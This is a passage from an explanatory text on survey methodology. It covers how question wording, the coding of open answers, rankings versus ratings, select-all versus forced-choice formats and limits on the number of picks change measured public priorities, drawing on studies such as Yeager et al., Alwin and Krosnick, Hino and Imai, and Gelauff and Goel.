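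Adding an option can also take support from the options already there. Good Authority compares two polls about the 2009 arrest of Henry Louis Gates, a Harvard professor, by police officer James Crowley. In the poll that listed "both are to blame" as an option, 29 per cent chose it and 11 per cent blamed Crowley alone. In the poll that didn't list it, 10 per cent still gave that answer and 25 per cent blamed Crowley. These were separate polls, so the missing option may not account for the whole difference.

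People may also take the options as a clue to what is normal. Pasek and Krosnick describe an experiment in which respondents reported how much television they watched. When "more than 2½ hours" was the highest category, 16 per cent chose it. When the researchers divided the same range into five categories, nearly 40 per cent chose one of them. Respondents seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale described an average person. A list of public concerns could have a similar effect if it gave three entries to crime and one to the environment, although the experiment didn't test this.

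### Limits set by an open question

Open questions avoid these problems but have other limits. In the 1980s, for example, Americans rarely named nuclear war when pollsters asked for the most important problem facing the country, and researchers ran experiments to find out why. Fiske reviewed the evidence in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* and found that the average adult believed a nuclear war would be horrific but showed little emotion about the prospect and did little in response. People may seldom think of such a belief during an interview, even if they hold it strongly.

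Another possible explanation is the question's wording. "Facing the country today" directs attention to one country and to the present, and a future war between nuclear powers fits neither description well. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, tested this kind of explanation with another slow-moving threat, global warming. In September 2009 they randomly assigned 906 American adults to four versions of an open question and counted the first problem each person named.

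| What the question asked for | Economy or unemployment (%) | Global warming or environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49 | 1 |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32 | 7 |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21 | 14 |
| Most serious problem the world will face in future if nobody acts to stop it | 10 | 25 |

With each step down the table, the figure for the economy fell and the figure for the environment rose, until the environment was the most common answer. People who expect a danger to be dealt with in time might not name it as a future problem, but the last phrase lets them say that it would be serious if everyone ignored it.

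A telephone survey of 1,005 adults two months later compared only the first and last versions. Mentions of the economy fell from 54 per cent with the first version to 16 per cent with the last, and mentions of the environment rose from 2 to 21 per cent. In a third experiment, changing "important" to "serious" in the traditional question made little difference. The share naming the economy fell from 51 to 46 per cent, while the environment stayed at 1 per cent.

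Mentions of nuclear weapons did not rise in the same way. Nobody in the first experiment named them as the country's main problem today, and only 2 or 3 per cent named them when asked about the world's future. This shows that changing the period and place in a question doesn't bring every distant danger to mind. It can't establish why people rarely named nuclear war in the 1980s, because the Cold War had been over for nearly 20 years by the time of the experiment.

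Yeager and colleagues' last version covers something different from the traditional question, and they recommend using the two together. They do not claim that it shows what Americans really care about most. In their telephone survey, 76 per cent of those who answered this version wanted the government to put "a lot" or "a great deal" of effort into future problems of this kind. A pollster who asks only about the country today would therefore miss something many people want the government to work on.

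Other changes of wording seem to matter much less. In a split-ballot experiment in one American state, Min, Ghanem and Evatt (2007), in *Using A Split-ballot Survey to Explore the Robustness of the 'MIP' Question*, compared questions about society with questions about the respondent personally, the word "problem" with the word "issue", and different question orders. The lists of public concerns were highly correlated in all three comparisons. None of the versions asked people to think about the future or the rest of the world, which may be why the results differ so much from those of Yeager and colleagues.

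A high correlation can also hide large changes. In the first experiment by Yeager and colleagues, the percentages for the 22 named problems in the "country today" and "world today" versions have a correlation of about 0.92. Yet the economy fell by 17 points between them and the environment rose from 1 per cent to 7. The correlation stays high because the economy is far ahead in both versions, and a single dominant item can produce most of a correlation. The economy loses its lead in the last version, whose correlation with the first is only about 0.25. A correlation of 0.92 may be enough for a researcher who wants to know whether the public's general agenda has changed, but someone who follows one smaller issue should look at its own percentage.

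### Sorting the free answers

Deciding where to count an answer such as Ana's "my rent" is called coding. It gives analysts much of the control over the result that list-writers have in a closed question. KFF's coders, for example, counted answers about unemployment and about jobs moving overseas under "economy and jobs". They put Medicare, which 3 per cent of voters had named, under health care. Had they counted it separately, health care might have fallen from 21 per cent to about 18, level with foreign policy. The rated list had separate items for Medicare and the health reform law, so the two versions of the survey divided the subject differently.

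The 2004 result for moral values also depends partly on how answers were coded. Pew Research Center counted 9 per cent under that heading and separately counted 3 per cent who named abortion, 2 per cent who named a candidate's religiosity or morals, and 5 per cent who named honesty or integrity. A coder with a broader definition of moral values could have combined all four categories and reported up to 19 per cent. That would have put moral values ahead of the economy but still well behind Iraq, so coding can explain some of the gap between the open answers and the list, but not why the top issue differed.

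Broad categories tend to rank higher than narrow ones. In December 2025, AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) asked Americans to name up to five priorities for the government in their own words. About 70 per cent mentioned at least one economic issue, compared with 44 per cent for immigration and 41 per cent for health care. But only 43 per cent mentioned an issue related to personal finances. If the pollsters had published that narrower category instead, personal finances, immigration and health care would have been nearly tied.

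Coding can also greatly affect results when a listed phrase has many near-synonyms. The online textbook Intropsych cites a study by Schuman and Presser that asked for the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. From a list, 61.5 per cent chose "to think for themselves", but only 4.6 per cent gave that answer unprompted. Some parents who would have chosen the phrase may have said "independence" or "common sense" instead, which a coder could reasonably have put in a different category. Part of the gap may therefore come from word choice rather than different priorities.

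Napolitan News Service used Sensemaker, a tool built on Google's Gemini language model, to categorise and summarise the open-ended answers in its June 2026 survey of 2,000 registered voters. One category combined Iran, foreign policy and war, and included answers from 18 per cent of Republicans. Donald Trump was the second most common answer among Democrats, at 14 per cent. Few pollsters would put a president's name on a list of issues, so a closed question would probably have missed that answer. Automatic sorting makes open questions much cheaper, but someone still has to decide whether Iran and war belong in the same category.

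Coding open answers has one advantage over writing a fixed list, which is that other people can later regroup the original answers, if the analyst keeps them, and see whether the order of priorities changes. Answers to a closed question can't show what respondents would have said about an issue that wasn't on the list.

### The case for open questions

A long-standing objection to open questions is that they favour people who are good at putting their thoughts into words. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, examined this with data from the Center for Political Studies, an American research centre. Almost everyone answered, and the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer open questions in general. These findings are more reassuring about who answers than about the quality of the answers, since people can respond even if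 they struggle to express themselves.

Geer then tested whether the answers reflect people's important concerns or merely whatever is on their minds. In an experiment described in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (1991), he found that, on balance, they reflect important concerns, and he encouraged pollsters to use more open questions. His conclusion is about people's concerns in general, so it doesn't establish that people care more about the issue they name first than the one they would have named third, or that "most important problem" answers track how people want public money spent.

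In *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns*, Ferrario and Stantcheva (2022) make a different argument for open questions. A researcher who writes a list has to guess what people think about a policy, and the list may then prompt them to agree with the guess. Ferrario and Stantcheva asked open questions about income and estate taxes and analysed the text of the answers. People wrote mostly about distribution, fairness and whether they trusted the government, and much less about efficiency, which economists might expect to be part of how people judge a tax. The answers also differed greatly between the parties, which suggests they were more than stray thoughts.

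Pasek and Krosnick add that open questions make it harder to answer without thinking, because they offer no plausible-looking option to pick. They still consider closed questions a good choice when researchers know the full range of possible answers, and they recommend asking an open version first to find that range. Pew's lists suggest why this step needs repeating. Moral values led the closed question in 2004 but was not on the 2008 list. The open answers support dropping it, since mentions had fallen from 9 per cent to 2. Pew also dropped taxes, which the open answers do not support, because mentions of taxes had risen from 1 per cent to 6.

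Schuman did much to show how far answers depend on questions, but he still found polls informative. In *Comment on David Moore's “What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us”*, Schuman (2012) rejected as equally naïve both "survey fundamentalism", which takes the percentages in a report as a literal picture of public opinion, and "survey cynicism", which dismisses them because pollsters can supposedly get any result they like. If he had only one reasonable question on a subject, he would pay attention to its result, but he would prefer to have two versions because he would learn something different from each.

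He thought that changes over time and differences between groups were less likely to mislead than single percentages, because people usually report them in general terms, such as "men believe this more than women". KFF's results fit that view for Medicare, since older voters cared more about Medicare in both versions. The figures for Republicans and the deficit suggest that the view is less reliable for judging where an issue ranks within a group.

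One of Schuman's own surveys shows what he meant by using judgment. A medical society asked the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center, which he directed, to measure support for using animals from pounds in research. He agreed only on condition that an opponent of the practice help write the questionnaire. The two sides settled all but two of their disagreements about wording, and for those two Schuman gave each side's version to a different part of the sample. The wording made little difference in one case but clearly changed the result in the other, and the two sides had to work out how to report that result.

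## Experiments comparing rankings with ratings

After choosing a list of items, pollsters must decide whether to have people rank or rate them. Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared the two methods in a split-ballot experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of American attitudes. The items were thirteen qualities that adults might want in a child, such as honesty, obedience and an interest in how things work. Sociologists already used such lists to study social class, because Melvin Kohn had found that working-class parents stressed conformity to outside authority while middle-class parents put more emphasis on self-direction.

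In the ranking version, respondents picked the three most desirable qualities and then the most desirable of those three. They then picked the three least important and the least important of all. Their answers sort the thirteen qualities into five levels, with seven tied in the middle. In the rating version, respondents scored each quality separately on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on the same experiment, gives the answers of 655 parents who ranked the qualities and 318 who rated them.

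| Quality | Among the three most desirable (%) | Rated extremely important (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Good sense and sound judgement | 41.1 | 40.3 |
| Responsible | 34.2 | 38.1 |
| Obeys parents | 31.6 | 44.7 |
| Considerate | 25.3 | 36.8 |
| Good manners | 24.5 | 29.6 |
| Tries hard | 17.2 | 29.2 |
| Interested in how things happen | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Self-control | 13.7 | 35.5 |
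| Gets along with others | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Neat and clean | 6.4 | 24.8 |
| Good student | 5.8 | 23.6 |
| Acts as a child should | 3.4 | 24.8 |

The qualities came out in nearly the same order in both formats. By average score, honesty came first and acting as a child should came last in both, and the rank correlation was 0.966. The rank correlation between the shares in the table is slightly lower, at about 0.92, and some qualities would look quite different in a press report. Only 3.4 per cent of parents put "acts as a child should" among their top three, but a quarter rated it extremely important. Self-control was ninth in the rankings and sixth in the ratings. Obedience overtook good sense in the ratings, but by only four points among 318 people, which could be chance.

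Unlike the top-3 shares, the threshold shares have no fixed total. They add up to about 445 per cent, so parents called an average of about 4.45 qualities extremely important.

### One scale or two

Averages don't show which answers go together in the same person, so Alwin and Krosnick used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying tendencies behind many answers. The rankings fitted Kohn's picture of a single scale from conformity to self-direction. Parents who placed obedience, manners and cleanliness high tended to place good judgement, responsibility and curiosity low. The ratings required two factors, one for each group of qualities. The factors had a correlation of +0.678, so parents who valued conformity more than other parents did also tended to value self-direction more.

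A researcher who had only the rankings would conclude that parents who value obedience more tend to value independence less, while one who had only the ratings would conclude the opposite.

To make the ratings comparable with the rankings, Alwin and Krosnick used a weighted difference between the two rating factors to measure how far a parent favoured self-direction over conformity. Education, occupation, income, race and religion together explained 44 per cent of the variation in the ranking measure but only 27 per cent in the rating measure. They took this as a reason to keep using rankings. The argument works only if the stronger link reflects what parents value. They also say that ranking takes considerable cognitive sophistication, and education was the strongest predictor in both formats, so schooling may affect how parents handle the task as well as what they want in a child. In *A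 Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin returned to whether such links survive a change of format.

### Why the structures differ

Both pictures of parents can be accurate. Suppose four parents value obedience and curiosity to these degrees on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Parent | Obedience | Curiosity | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | obedience |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | curiosity |
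| 3 | 30 | 20 | obedience |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | curiosity |

If the parents report these numbers as ratings, the two qualities correlate at about +0.95, because the first two parents care a lot about both and the other two care little about either. In the rankings the correlation is −1, because anyone who puts one quality first must put the other second. The ratings vary mainly with how much each parent cares overall, which the rankings leave out.

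Real ratings are harder to interpret. When everything on a list is desirable, answers cluster at the top of the scale, which researchers call end-piling. In the 1980 survey, with answers scored from 0 to 4, all thirteen averages fell between 2.71 and 3.64, where 3 stood for "very important". All thirteen ratings were also positively correlated with one another. Alwin and Krosnick suspected that parents differed in which part of the scale they used. A parent who tends to give high scores would rate both obedience and curiosity highly, whatever she thinks of either. Hino and Imai (2008) note in *Ranking vs. Rating* that about one respondent in ten gave all thirteen qualities the same rating.

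Rankings push the correlations the other way. Suppose that people rank *m* items, that the ranks of each item have the same variance σ², and that *r* is the average correlation between two items. Everyone's ranks add up to the same total, so the variance of that total is zero:

$$m\sigma^{2} + m(m-1)\,r\,\sigma^{2} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = -\frac{1}{m-1}.$$

The average correlation between items is therefore −0.33 with four items and −0.09 with twelve, even if everyone ranks at random. Some pairs can still correlate positively, but others must then correlate more negatively to keep the average the same. In ordinary factor analysis, all of these correlations count as evidence of what people think, so the arithmetic of ranking can produce a scale with two opposing ends.

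Alwin and Krosnick used a version of factor analysis that allows for the fixed total. Their method still requires the thirteen qualities' weights on the scale to add up to zero, so some qualities had to fall at each end. The answers could determine only which qualities fell at which end, and the result was consistent with Kohn's theory.

### Getting people to draw distinctions

Some researchers keep the rating scale but give respondents another task first. In one method, people pick the most and least important values from a list and then rate all of them. In another, they rank the list before rating it. In experiments with lists of nine and eighteen values, both methods spread the ratings out more than rating alone and left fewer at the top of the scale, whether the scale ran from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100. In mail surveys of the general public, picking first also strengthened the links between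 people's ratings and their other answers.

A wider spread of ratings after a ranking task doesn't prove that the ratings are more accurate. Someone who values honesty and kindness equally may rate them differently to be consistent with the ranking she was just made to give. Ranking first can also shift ratings overall. Moors and colleagues cite a 1975 Israeli comparison in which people who ranked a list first gave consistently lower ratings afterwards.

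In their own study of Dutch work values, Moors and colleagues separated the ranking and rating tasks by two months and dealt with the problem in the analysis. Nearly 5,500 people ranked or rated 17 aspects of a job. For the ratings, the researchers used a statistical model that removes each person's general level of scoring, leaving only which aspects she scored above or below it. They then used latent class analysis to group people with similar patterns of preference.

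Rankings and ratings both produced one group that valued the work itself, such as interesting tasks and responsibility, and another that valued rewards and conditions, such as pay, job security and good hours. Membership was fairly stable across formats. Among people who rated first and ranked later, about 71 per cent of each group stayed in the matching group. Of those who had valued rewards and conditions, fewer than 1 per cent moved to the group that valued the work itself, and most of those who changed groups joined a third group that put social aspects of work first.

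The ratings also revealed a group that showed hardly any preferences, about 13 per cent of raters in the first round and 10 per cent in the second. The model keeps these people's answers from blurring the other groups, although it doesn't reduce non-differentiation. Of the people in this group who repeated the rating task two months later, fewer than half were in it again. Flat ratings therefore often seem to depend on how someone answers on the day rather than on a settled belief that everything matters equally.

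When people from this group had to rank the job aspects, they spread across the three ranking groups in about the same proportions as everyone else. Moors and colleagues conclude that forcing them to choose did not bias the results. This is good evidence that forced choice didn't distort the sizes of the groups, but it doesn't establish that each person's choices expressed a real preference.

Rankings and ratings differed more on pay. Among people who valued rewards and conditions, pay was the most preferred of the 17 job aspects in the first round of rankings. In the ratings it came fifth, behind pleasant colleagues, equal treatment, job security and good hours. Moors and colleagues speculate that people find it acceptable to name pay among their top three, since nearly everyone works for a living, but are reluctant to score it above other aspects of a job.

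Another alternative to rating is the scaled paired comparison, in which respondents see two items and indicate on a scale which one they prefer and how strongly. The method is practical for long lists because the survey can be designed so that each person skips some of the pairs. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) tested it against ordinary ratings in a survey experiment on liberal democracy. The comparisons took longer than the ratings, but the resulting measures were more reliable and did better on tests of whether they captured the intended values.

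Best-worst choice prevents people from rating every item the same, because they must name a most and a least important item in each set. Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, tested whether it gives the same order as a ranking. Before the 2006 American congressional elections, respondents saw freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality in ten sets of three. Each pair of values appeared in three sets, so he could check whether people chose between them consistently. After the elections, respondents ranked all five values.

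About 70 per cent of the 812 people who completed the sets made choices that formed a consistent order from first to last. If coin tosses had decided each of the ten pairs, only about 12 per cent would have had a consistent order. Freedom was the most common first choice in both tasks. Individuals' answers matched less closely, with a median correlation of 0.70 between a person's best-worst order and her ranking. About 12 per cent of people had a negative correlation, meaning their two orders tended to run in opposite directions. Jacoby thinks measurement error is the more likely cause of these differences, though some people may have changed their minds around the election.

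In Jacoby's study, the rankings took less time than the best-worst choices and explained more of the variation in which party people identified with (35 per cent, compared with 23 per cent). The study had no rating task, so it can't show whether best-worst choice improves on ratings. Quirk's, a market research magazine, reports that in 2008 Lee, Louviere and Soutar replaced the ratings in the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard questionnaire on personal values, with best-worst choices and found that the choices measured the intended values well.

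### Materialists and postmaterialists

The best-known dispute over ranking concerns a short question about national goals. Respondents choose the two most important of four: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions, and protecting freedom of speech. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart classed people who chose the first two as materialists, people who chose the last two as postmaterialists, and everyone else as mixed. He used the answers to argue that rich societies were moving from materialist to postmaterialist values. Both the Eurobarometer and the World Values Survey adopted his questions.

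The question format determines part of the result. A person's materialist and postmaterialist choices always add up to two, so nobody can score high on both or low on both. The four goals form six possible pairs, so if everybody picked at random, a sixth of the public would count as materialists, a sixth as postmaterialists and two thirds as mixed.

Inglehart also had people rank a longer list of twelve goals. His factor analysis of European answers from 1973 found a single dimension, with goals such as more say at work at one end and order and a stable economy at the other. Critics argued that the ranking task had created this opposition. When Clive Bean and Elim Papadakis asked Australians to rate the twelve goals, people who rated some goals highly tended to rate the others highly too. But their respondents had rated and ranked the goals in the same questionnaire, so one task could have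 influenced the other.

Hino and Imai removed that problem in a survey after Japan's 2007 upper-house election by randomly assigning people to rank the twelve goals or rate them on an 11-point scale. At first, each format reproduced the earlier findings. The rankings produced one dimension with materialist and postmaterialist goals at opposite ends, while people who rated one goal highly tended to rate the others highly too.

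Hino and Imai then corrected both sets of answers. For the ratings, they added a factor that affects every goal equally, to account for differences in how people use the scale. For the rankings, they assumed that each person has an unobserved score for every goal, and that her ranking reflects only how far each score lies above or below her own average. After these corrections, materialism and postmaterialism were two separate dimensions that correlated positively, at +0.418 in the rankings and +0.794 in the ratings. They concluded that Inglehart's single dimension was an artefact of his ranking questions and how he analysed them.

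The figure for the rankings depends heavily on the model. Rankings leave out how much people care overall, so by themselves they can't show whether people who care more about order also care more about free speech. That information has to come from the model's assumptions. With Inglehart's original scoring, the correlation fell to +0.255. Only about a quarter of respondents had ranked the goals in full accordance with his scheme. Hino and Imai also left out people whose answers contradicted each other in certain ways, so the 522 rankers and 811 raters they compared were no longer purely random groups. The ratings provide more direct evidence that the two kinds of goals go together, though correcting them for generous use of the scale also requires assuming that it raises all twelve scores equally.

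Hino and Imai report that Inglehart defended rankings by arguing that values are about priorities, so a question about them should force people to choose. He said ratings inflate positive correlations because many respondents "race down the list" giving everything a high or low score. He admitted that his factor analysis was unconventional but considered the bias minor with twelve items. The formula above partly supports him, since the forced correlation averages only −0.09 on the twelve-item list, though it averages −0.33 on the widely used four-item list.

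Hino and Imai's results seriously weaken the claim that postmaterialists and materialists want opposing things. They also point out that Inglehart's theory draws on Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people turn to higher needs once they have met their basic ones. Someone who has come to want more say in government should still want safety and a stable economy. But like the four parents, citizens who care about both kinds of goals can differ in which they put first. Inglehart's question can record that difference, as long as readers don't take "postmaterialist" to mean "indifferent to order and prices".

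*The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change* (Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues, 1999) tested a different weakness of the four-goal list, which is that its only economic goal is fighting rising prices. Someone who fears losing her job but isn't worried about prices can't express that fear, so she may choose free speech and more say in government and count as a postmaterialist. In survey experiments, replacing the inflation goal with one about unemployment substantially changed who counted as materialist or postmaterialist where unemployment was a major concern. A growing share of postmaterialists may therefore partly reflect a change in economic worries from prices to jobs.

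A rating question with the same four goals would also miss her concern about jobs, but she would not have to choose another goal in place of jobs.

### The case for each format

Supporters of ranking share Inglehart's view that people should have to choose, since money and time are limited. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites a warning from the psychologist Norman Feather that an easier task may make people less willing to decide what matters more. Its review of earlier studies found that rankings were slightly more stable when people repeated the task. Jacoby argues on theoretical grounds that values guide behaviour when people have to compare them, so their order matters more than how strongly someone feels about any one of them.

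The main argument for ratings is that they allow sincere ties, which *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* calls "valid straightlining". Ranking takes three times as long as rating, according to one estimate in *The Measurement of Values for Children*. The report also cites a 1980 study in which ratings predicted other variables somewhat better than rankings did, whereas Alwin and Krosnick found the opposite.

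The choice between rankings and ratings may matter fairly little for a published list of averages, since the two methods produced closely matching orders in 1980. It matters much more for claims that one value comes at the expense of another. When a survey includes both tasks, Hino and Imai think it is better to ask for the ratings first, but they warn that the first answers may still influence the second.

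## Experiments and real votes on how many items people may choose

Many surveys use select-all or top-k questions instead of asking for a full ranking or a rating. Both the percentages and the order of the items can depend on how many items people may choose and whether they have to answer for each one.

### Ticking boxes or answering yes or no

Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, describe a split-ballot experiment that Pew Research Center ran in the summer of 2018 with 4,581 American adults. The survey asked about twelve unpleasant experiences, six concerning the respondent personally and six concerning the respondent or anyone in the immediate family. A random half of the sample saw the experiences in two lists and ticked the ones that applied, and the other half answered yes or no for each experience. The table gives five of the twelve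 results.

| Experience | Select-all (%) | Forced choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman (self) | 36 | 52 |
| Denied health insurance coverage (self) | 13 | 19 |
| Lost a job and struggled to find another (self or family) | 51 | 63 |
| Filed for bankruptcy (self or family) | 27 | 37 |
| Treated for drug or alcohol addiction (self or family) | 28 | 32 |

All twelve figures were higher with forced choice, by an average of about 8 points according to Lau and Kennedy. The order stayed the same for the six personal experiences, and only bankruptcy and addiction swapped places on the family list.

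Forced-choice figures may be higher because people who skim a select-all list stop before they have ticked everything that applies, which would make the select-all figures too low. Another possible reason is acquiescence, the tendency of some people to say yes to whatever a question proposes, which would make the forced-choice figures too high. Lau and Kennedy think the first explanation fits their results better. People are more likely to hide an addiction than to invent one, and respondents had no social reason to report misfortunes that hadn't happened. The "yes" option also read "Yes, has happened to me" instead of a plain "Yes", which makes automatic agreement less likely. Pew Research Center now uses forced choice in its online surveys whenever possible.

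That argument works for embarrassing facts such as bankruptcy but not for priorities, because calling crime or health care a priority isn't embarrassing. Someone who hardly cares about an issue can also easily say yes to it, so forced-choice percentages for priorities could be too high even if those for bankruptcy are accurate.

An earlier Pew experiment used a question closer to one about priorities. In September 2017, 4,867 adults, again randomly assigned to the two formats, reported which of several traits described them well. "Honor and duty are my core values" was selected by 44 per cent with select-all and 78 per cent with forced choice, and ranked fourth and second respectively. Lau and Kennedy don't know why the difference was so large for this item, but they note that vague attitudes tend to be more sensitive to question format than concrete behaviour. The stable order in the 2018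 experiment may therefore not carry over to lists of values.

### A reversal on immigration

The Cooperative Election Survey, a large academic survey of Americans, switched its immigration policy questions from select-all to forced choice. According to Good Authority, support for more border patrols rose from 46 per cent in 2017, the last year of the old format, to 67 per cent in 2019, the first year of the new one. Support for giving undocumented immigrants legal status rose from 54 to 64 per cent. Legal status therefore went from 8 points ahead of border patrols to 3 points behind.

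Opinion may also have changed in those two years. But a general shift for or against immigration would probably have moved the two figures in opposite directions, and both rose, each by nearly the same amount among Democrats as among Republicans. The new format is therefore the more likely reason for most of the increase. It is less certain that the format caused the reversal, which happened because support for border patrols rose 11 points more than support for legal status. If changing opinion contributed more than 3 of those 11 points, the new format alone would not have reversed the order.

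Good Authority argues that people weren't just choosing at random in the forced-choice version, because random answers wouldn't produce this pattern. This argument isn't entirely convincing, because people who had left a box blank for lack of an opinion might well pick yes or no at random once they had to answer. About half of them would say yes, which would raise support for both policies in both parties.

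### How large the difference is

YouGov ran two more experiments in 2023. In the first, half of the respondents answered separate yes-or-no questions about a dozen experiences and identities. For each one, the other half ticked everyone it applied to from a list of people, such as themselves, a relative or a friend. The median difference between the two formats was 4 points. The largest difference was for having ever owned a smartphone, at 90 per cent with separate questions and 75 per cent with the list. YouGov reports that the higher figure is closer to census data. For being vegetarian, the figures were 6 and 5 per cent.

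The second experiment asked people which of twelve drinks they had ever tried. Asking about each drink separately gave higher figures than using a single list, such as 84 per cent instead of 74 for wine, but the drinks ranked in a similar order. One of the drinks was water, which everybody has tried. When asked about it separately, 99 per cent said they had tried it, compared with 93 per cent who selected it from the list.

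Young people were the most likely to leave out water. Among adults under 30, 16 per cent did not tick it on the list, and 4 per cent did not say yes when asked about it separately. Among those aged 45 and over, the figures were 2 and 0 per cent. A select-all list can therefore make an item look less common among young people because more of them leave boxes blank.

The water question can show that someone failed to say yes when they should have, but it can't detect false yeses, because a person who says yes to everything still answers it correctly. Detecting those would require asking about a drink that doesn't exist.

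Earlier surveys of students at Washington State University probably found a gap of about 7 percentage points between select-all and forced-choice questions, close to Pew's result. The students chose an average of 3.6 options with select-all and 4.5 with forced choice. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, a review for researchers who study how people use products, reports a gap of less than 1 point because it divides both averages by the 128 options in all the surveys combined. That would mean the students in the select-all group ticked fewer than 3 per cent of the boxes, which is implausibly low. The averages are more likely to be for single questions, which had about 13 options each.

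Comparing the number of options chosen avoids this problem. Respondents chose 25 per cent more options under forced choice in the Washington State surveys, 14 per cent more in a 1994 study of 2,210 high school students, and 31 per cent more in Pew's 2018 experiment. The largest difference in the review was in a British study with 16 options, where forced choice raised the percentages by an average of 24 points.

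The review also reports two new tests, in which 201 and 260 people answered questions about websites they had used. Yes-or-no questions arranged in a grid gave almost exactly the same figure as select-all. Separate yes-or-no questions gave a figure 3 points higher, which could be chance. With so few people, the tests could have missed a real gap of about 4 points for the grid and nearly 7 points for the separate questions.

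Respondents preferred select-all by 72 per cent to 13 in the grid test. The review recommends it for most product research, partly because items usually rank in the same order in either format. Lau and Kennedy agree that either format will do when only the order matters, and differ from the review mainly over the percentages. But the results for "honor and duty" and border patrols suggest that the format can change the order too.

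### Changing the number of picks

A limit on the number of picks prevents people from ticking everything, but somebody has to choose the limit. The most direct test of the limit's effect would randomly assign people to pick one, three or five concerns from the same list of public issues. Such experiments seem to be rare. Cities that use participatory budgeting have to choose a format, yet Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, knew of only one earlier study that could help officials judge which formats voters find easiest and most expressive. The 1980 experiment on qualities in children compared a top-three choice with ratings but didn't vary the number of picks.

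Hosseini and colleagues varied the number of items people could choose in SP-Rank, their experiment on populations, film earnings and painting prices. People saw five items at a time and either picked one, two or three of them or ranked all five. When the answers were combined under the maximin rule, the correlation with the true order was between 0.36 and 0.41 for every format, and full rankings were no more accurate than single choices.

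The format mattered more when the researchers also used people's predictions of how others would answer. Their method favours answers that are more popular than people predicted, because it assumes these often come from people who know more. Among people who predicted the full order others would give, the correlation with the truth was 0.61 for those who named one item, 0.92 for those who picked three and 0.86 for those who ranked all five. Three picks were therefore about as useful as a full ranking and much better than one. Because these questions had correct answers, the experiment can't show how many picks would best represent people's priorities.

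The number of picks also affects how many respondents a survey needs. Garg, Gelauff and colleagues (2019), in *Who is in Your Top Three?*, worked out how quickly the risk of putting two items in the wrong order falls as more people answer. Suppose that item *i* is more popular than item *j*. Let $t_i$ be the probability that a person picks *i* but not *j*, and $t_j$ the probability that she picks *j* but not *i*. After *N* people have answered, a rearranged version of their formula gives the probability of the wrong order as at most

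$$\left(1-\left(\sqrt{t_i}-\sqrt{t_j}\right)^2\right)^N.$$

For example, if each person may pick one item, 12 per cent might choose *i* but not *j*, and 8 per cent *j* but not *i*. With 400 respondents, the risk of ranking the two in the wrong order is then at most about 20 per cent. If people may pick three items and the figures rise to 30 and 20 per cent, the risk is at most about 2 per cent. The ratio is three to two in both cases, but with three picks more people choose exactly one of the two items, so more answers help to rank them.

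In one set of votes that Garg and colleagues analysed, 400 voters would identify the best item 80 per cent of the time if each named one favourite, and 99.9 per cent of the time if each named two. They concluded that participatory budgeting elections had usually allowed too few picks. In a standard model where each voter's ranking differs from one shared order only by random error, the best number of picks can be as high as half the items on the list, even when the aim is to find a single winner.

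This advice applies only when different numbers of picks would lead to the same result with enough voters. Garg and colleagues found that this was often roughly true in practice, especially for a small set of winners. But a polarising item can win with one pick and lose with two, as A did in the earlier example of 100 people. A larger sample would then make each result more stable, but the two would still differ. Garg and colleagues doubt there is a principled reason to prefer four picks to eight when a city wants to choose six to ten projects from more than twenty.

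### Votes on public projects

Cities that use participatory budgeting have set very different limits on how many projects people may choose. Yang and colleagues list a maximum of 3 in Rome in 2019, 5 in Montreal in 2021, 10 in Lyon in 2022 and 15 in Warsaw from 2020.

Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, measured how much limits on the number of choices could matter. They used votes from a Stanford University online platform that has hosted more than 150 budgeting processes, mostly in the United States. In 31 of the elections they studied, voters had ranked several projects. Gelauff and Goel counted only the first choice on each of these ballots, then the first two, and so on up to five, and compared how each count would have divided the budget.

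| Choices counted per voter | Similarity to the one-choice budget |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.76 |

On this scale, 1 means two budgets are divided the same way and 0 means they share no projects. Two budgets that each funded four equally expensive projects, three of them the same, would score 0.75. Changing from one choice to five therefore had about the same effect as replacing one project in four. Borda and the top-three count produced nearly identical budgets, with similarities of 0.97 to 0.98.

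Because the rankings stay fixed, these figures show only the effect of counting. Some elections offer a partial test of the ballot's effect, because after their official vote, voters could fill in a second ballot in a different format for research only. In most of these elections, the typical voter's official choices overlapped with her own second ballot at least as much as with anyone else's, so preferences did carry over from one format to the other.

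In 11 elections, the same voters picked projects on one ballot and ranked them on another. Gelauff and Goel shortened each ranking to the number of projects the voter had picked. The picked projects and the top-ranked projects had nearly the same average cost. This gives limited support to the common assumption that people pick the items they would rank highest, since two different sets of projects can cost the same.

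### Limiting the cost instead of the number

A knapsack ballot lets voters choose as many projects as they like if the total cost fits the budget. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) describes one with an on-screen bar showing how much of the budget the voter has used. Boston adopted it as the official ballot for its youth budgeting vote in 2016.

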